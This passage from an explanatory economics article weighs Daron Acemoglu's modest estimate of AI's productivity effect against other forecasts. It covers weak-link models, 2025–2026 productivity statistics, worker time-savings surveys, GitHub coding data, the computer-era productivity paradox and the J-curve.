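|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 15.2% |
| 1 (constant share of spending) | 10% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 90% |

In logarithms, the theorem gives a gain of 0.10 × ln 10 = 0.23, or a rise of 25.9 percent. This is exact only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others. As writing gets cheaper, producers then spend a smaller share of their budget on it, and output rises by less than the theorem predicts.

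Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to include these second-order effects. They depend on how easily producers can substitute one input for another, on returns to scale, and on the links between industries, all of which Baqaee and Farhi say the first-order formula ignores. Where substitution is difficult, losses are larger than the formula predicts. If writing became ten times as expensive, output would fall by 47 percent with inputs used in fixed proportions, compared with 21 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 1.

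Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) notes, for example, that the oil sector is small, but rapid increases in oil prices came before almost all US recessions. Baqaee and Farhi found that second-order effects almost triple the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Over longer periods, industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, which lowers average productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that this reduced cumulative US TFP growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

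Complementarity does not make Acemoglu's figure too high, however. He measures savings as a percentage of cost, so his formula gives the saving when producers keep the same mix of tasks. In the example, that saving is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 percent of the total cost, which is equivalent to the 9.9 percent rise in output under fixed proportions. Any substitution would increase the saving. Complementarity could make other forecasts too high if they are based on very large productivity gains and the assumption that people will keep spending as much on the tasks that AI makes cheap.

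### Weak links and explosive growth

Weak links are tasks that AI improves little and that other tasks cannot replace. They are a reason to doubt explosive growth even if AI transforms most work, whereas Acemoglu's doubt rests on AI affecting few tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts his other illustration, the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed.

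Jones and Tonetti built this idea into a model in which AI automates both production and research. Even if AI could do every task but one without limit, total output would be no greater than the output of that one task. When they assume AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. When they assume the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but only in about 2060, after the last weak links are gone. Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), quotes their estimate that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and says weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less than AI researchers do.

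These dates depend on past automation being a good guide. Earlier machines took over one group of tasks at a time and left many that only people could do. AI that could do nearly all mental work, together with capable robots, would leave far fewer weak links, and Jones and Tonetti's historical data cannot show how soon that might happen.

Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish on AI" but still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that such growth would require five conditions at once. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what it automates. Firms must invest and find buyers for the extra output. Cyber incidents caused by AI must not destroy much of the gain, and automated research must make technology itself advance explosively. Weak links matter most for the spending condition.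 In the writing example with fixed proportions, a tenfold improvement reduces writing from 10 percent of spending to about 1 percent, so another tenfold improvement would add only about 1 percent to output.

Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They still consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline, but they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. After ten years, GDP would be about 27 percent higher with 4.5 percent annual growth than with the current rate of about 2 percent, compared with a gain of about 1 percent in Acemoglu's benchmark.

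## Productivity data to late 2026 and the comparison with the computer era

About two and a half years of Acemoglu's ten-year forecast have passed. If the gains arrived evenly, AI would by now have raised US TFP by about 0.17 percent on his estimate and by about 1.7 percent on Aghion and Bunel's. The national statistics are too noisy for a gain as small as Acemoglu's to be visible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' early estimates, as reported by Newsroom America, put annualized growth in output per hour at 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 percent in the third. The gap between those two rates amounts to about half a percent of output per hour in a single quarter, three times what AI would have added to TFP since 2024 on Acemoglu's estimate.

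A gain of 1.7 percent would be noticeable, but economists would still have to separate it from everything else that affects productivity. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that US output per hour grew 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43 percent in 2015–2019. The difference of about 0.7 percentage points is close to what Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add to annual TFP growth. Economists disagree about how much of the increase AI caused.

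### Whether a take-off is visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist whose customer support study supplied one of Acemoglu's inputs, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that an AI take-off had become visible. His reasoning, as described by Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, was that the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace with hardly any more workers, which means productivity rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent that year, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. He cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend.

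Alex Imas also changed his mind. He had earlier seen no effect of AI in the national data, but in March 2026 he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision showed signs of gains from AI.

If AI caused all of the additional 1.3 points of productivity growth in 2025, Acemoglu's estimate is far too low. Even his highest figure for GDP, 1.56 percent over ten years, is only about 0.16 points a year. But growth in nonfarm business productivity has since slowed to 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that growth has averaged the same 2.1 percent since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

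This timing makes it harder to credit AI with the acceleration. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far" and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. In July, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) had similarly noted that financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

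Acemoglu forecast TFP, which has recently grown much more slowly than output per hour. The San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). That figure includes growth from all causes, so its resemblance to Acemoglu's annual figure for AI is a coincidence. If AI had added 0.68 percent that year, as Aghion and Bunel's path implies, other factors together would have had to lower TFP by about 0.6 percent.

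Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, has reached a similar result. He calculated that TFP does not explain the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and that adding the 2026 data makes the change in TFP negative (reported in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). One weak year cannot rule out a gain from AI, because TFP figures contain the errors in economists' estimates of output, labour and capital.

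The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, has looked for AI's effect at the industry level because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI. The baseline model in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs. The result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

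AI has raised GDP more clearly through investment than through productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate GDP without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. The estimated effect on GDP is only about 0.3 percent, mainly because Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

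That total is similar in size to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but it comes from additional demand and would largely disappear if the spending stopped and share prices fell, whereas Acemoglu's figure is a lasting fall in the cost of producing things. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large". In July he had suggested that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total to labour productivity growth since 2019. Acemoglu's GDP figures imply a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 percent after two and a half years, so Furman's rough number is much closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Aghion and Bunel's.

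### Hours saved at work

Another approach is to ask workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming use a representative online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. People who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The paper counts non-users as saving no time.

FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the latest results. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. The share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Over roughly the same period, the hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of all hours worked.

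These figures allow a rough check of two of Acemoglu's inputs. For every 100 hours of work, people spent 6.3 hours using AI and saved 2.2, so the same tasks would have taken 8.5 hours without it. That is a saving of 26 percent, close to the 27 percent that Acemoglu took from two early experiments. But he expected AI to be cost-effective in only 4.6 percent of the economy by 2034, and workers already use it for about 8 percent of their work. The survey therefore supports his figure for savings but suggests that his estimate of how widely AI would be used is too low.

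If all the saved hours became output, Acemoglu's labour share of 0.535 would turn them into a TFP gain of

0.022 × 0.535 = 0.012,

or 1.2 percent, nearly double his estimate for the whole decade. The gain would reach 0.66 percent if only 56 percent of the saved time became output. Some of these savings existed before his forecast began, so a stricter comparison would count only the recent increase of 0.6 points. That comes to about 0.3 percent, still roughly twice his path.

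Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the survey, made a similar calculation with earlier data in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). They found that users saved 5.4 percent of their own hours, which implied a productivity gain of 1.1 percent across the whole workforce. In the same St. Louis Fed article, they warned that such gains might not appear immediately in the productivity statistics. According to SmartBrief, they later estimated that savings of 1.6 percent of all hours had raised labour productivity by 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. At that ratio, savings of 2.2 percent would imply a gain of about 1.8 percent.

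The actual gain could well be smaller, because people are guessing how long their work would have taken and may spend some of the saved time on a longer break. The survey also leaves out what employers pay for AI. However, its highest answer is "more than 4" hours a week, which hides the largest savings. Brynjolfsson describes a small group of "power users" who have AI agents do in hours what used to take weeks.

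The survey also suggests that AI is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration in 2025. Hours saved rose by about half a percentage point between early 2025 and early 2026. Even if workers had turned all of that extra time into output, it would explain less than half of the additional 1.3 points in Brynjolfsson's figure.

Evidence from employers suggests that most are still at an early stage with AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The share among workers is much higher, perhaps because employees use AI on their own initiative and because the firm figure counts small and large firms equally. The St. Louis Fed found that by late 2025, about 15 percent of the sentences about productivity in US companies' earnings calls also mentioned AI. About 95 percent of the sentences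 that linked the two described gains expected in the future, compared with about three quarters of other sentences about productivity.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI adoption was "widespread but shallow". The executives reported larger productivity gains than were measured. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. If that pattern holds, Acemoglu's formula omits much of what firms gain from AI.

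### From code to finished software

Saving time on one task does not always speed up the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, using records of when and how each one used AI. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared how their output changed. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

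Software releases rose by only about 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed before anyone can use the code, an example of weak links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort. As an illustration, if writing code and the human work around it started with equal shares of the cost, and the human work didn't change, 2.8 times as much code would raise output by 24 percent at that elasticity. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 percent.

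They also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. New apps that don't increase total usage add little value for consumers. Firms may still benefit by writing the same software with fewer people, and app marketplace data don't include software that companies build for themselves.

These results support Acemoglu's decision to leave a programming experiment out of his baseline, since most of the gain in coding disappears before release. If developers worked the same hours as before, 30 percent more releases means they spent 23 percent less time on each one, slightly below his 27 percent. But the results also support the objection that experiments from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to 2034, since the effect on coding was more than four times as large with the newest type of tool as with the oldest.

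### Acemoglu's defence of the estimate in 2026

Acemoglu has not raised his forecast. In June 2026 he told *Fortune* that AI would add roughly 0.55 percent to TFP over the next decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated in the near term and GDP up by 1 to 1.5 percent. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his reasons. Automation raises productivity only where machines do a task much more cheaply or much better than people. If the improvement is marginal, or the cost of fitting AI into a business cancels it out, even widespread automation adds little. He said that for huge gains "we really, really need something close to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans across almost all mental work, and Acemoglu doubts that it is close.

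AI agents are the obvious challenge to this view because they can carry out a series of steps without help. In *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist*, a May 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Acemoglu argued that most jobs require people to switch between many different tasks, which current agents cannot do smoothly. In another article in the magazine, quoted by the MIT Stone Center, he called selling agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition" and said that developers should design them to extend what people can do.

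The gap between commits and releases supports Acemoglu's point about whole jobs. His figure of 5 percent of tasks is harder to defend, given how much work people already do with AI. He could answer that some of this use saves too little to cover its full cost, or that workers take much of the saved time as leisure, but he would need evidence for either answer.

Acemoglu is impressed by AI despite his doubts about its effect on productivity. *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that in April he called progress in AI "spell-binding" but rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would arrive within a few years. In October he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially "very important and transformative", but he suspected that AI companies were building a "distorted intelligence", which becomes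 more likely to malfunction as people demand more from it. The economist Joshua Gans replied that AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) also objected to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, arguing that it would discourage the experiments through which people discover uses for AI. If Acemoglu is right about malfunctions, firms will have to keep paying people to check what AI does, so they will save less.

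### The productivity paradox

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US computing capacity grew about a hundredfold in the 1970s and 1980s, yet growth in output per hour fell from more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s to roughly 1 percent in the 1980s. Brynjolfsson named this the productivity paradox in 1993. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has adapted Solow's line, saying AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

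Economists proposed four main explanations for the original paradox. Statisticians might be missing the gains, for example by treating the higher price of a better product as inflation. Firms might be using computers to take customers from one another, which would help the winners without raising total output. Managers might be buying computers that were not worth the money. Or the gains might be slow to arrive, because firms first had to learn how to use the machines.

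The fourth explanation gained support in the late 1990s, when US productivity growth accelerated. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that computers raised productivity when firms also changed how they organised work. But this only partly resolved the paradox. Growth slowed again in the 2000s. In 2014, Acemoglu and four co-authors found little evidence of faster productivity growth after the late 1990s in the manufacturing industries that relied most on information technology. Where output per worker did rise faster, output was falling and employment was falling even faster.

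Acemoglu's doubt about AI differs in kind from Solow's about computers. Solow looked back at heavy investment in computers and could not find the productivity gain people assumed it had produced. Acemoglu made a forecast from evidence about individual tasks, and his calculation gives a small gain even if the statistics are perfect. Weak productivity data are therefore a puzzle for people who expect a large effect from AI, but not for him.

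### The J-curve

The idea that gains arrive late has since become the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stays flat or dips while firms reorganise around a new technology, then rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output, and assigns 10 of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 units. The new procedures are valuable, but the statistics count the 10 workers' hours as labour and do not count the procedures as output, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. If the 10 then return to their old jobs and the new procedures let every worker produce 20 percent more, output rises to 120 units and measured productivity is a third higher than at its low point.

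Furman sees this happening now. He told Yicai, as 冯 reports, that some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI, without results so far, so their productivity has fallen. He said most firms barely use AI, while perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and gained a great deal. He expects the others to follow, and thinks labour productivity growth could rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year.

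History gives some reason to expect a delayed rise. Syverson (2026) describes AI as plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with uses across many kinds of production, and notes that earlier ones led to faster productivity growth. The full gains from steam and electricity took decades.

Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson both accept the J-curve but draw opposite conclusions from it. Acemoglu thinks the cost of reorganising may make the gain over ten years even smaller than he calculated. Brynjolfsson thinks US firms have already paid much of that cost and began to collect the returns in 2025. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing in AI "the potential to have massive productivity gains".

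The J-curve is compatible with almost any data unless its low point is dated, since its supporters can read weak growth as the dip and strong growth as the recovery. Brynjolfsson's version is easier to test because he has named the year the recovery began. If AI instead takes as long as electricity did, productivity could rise very little by 2034 and a great deal afterwards. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate and the prediction that AI will eventually transform the economy would then both be right.
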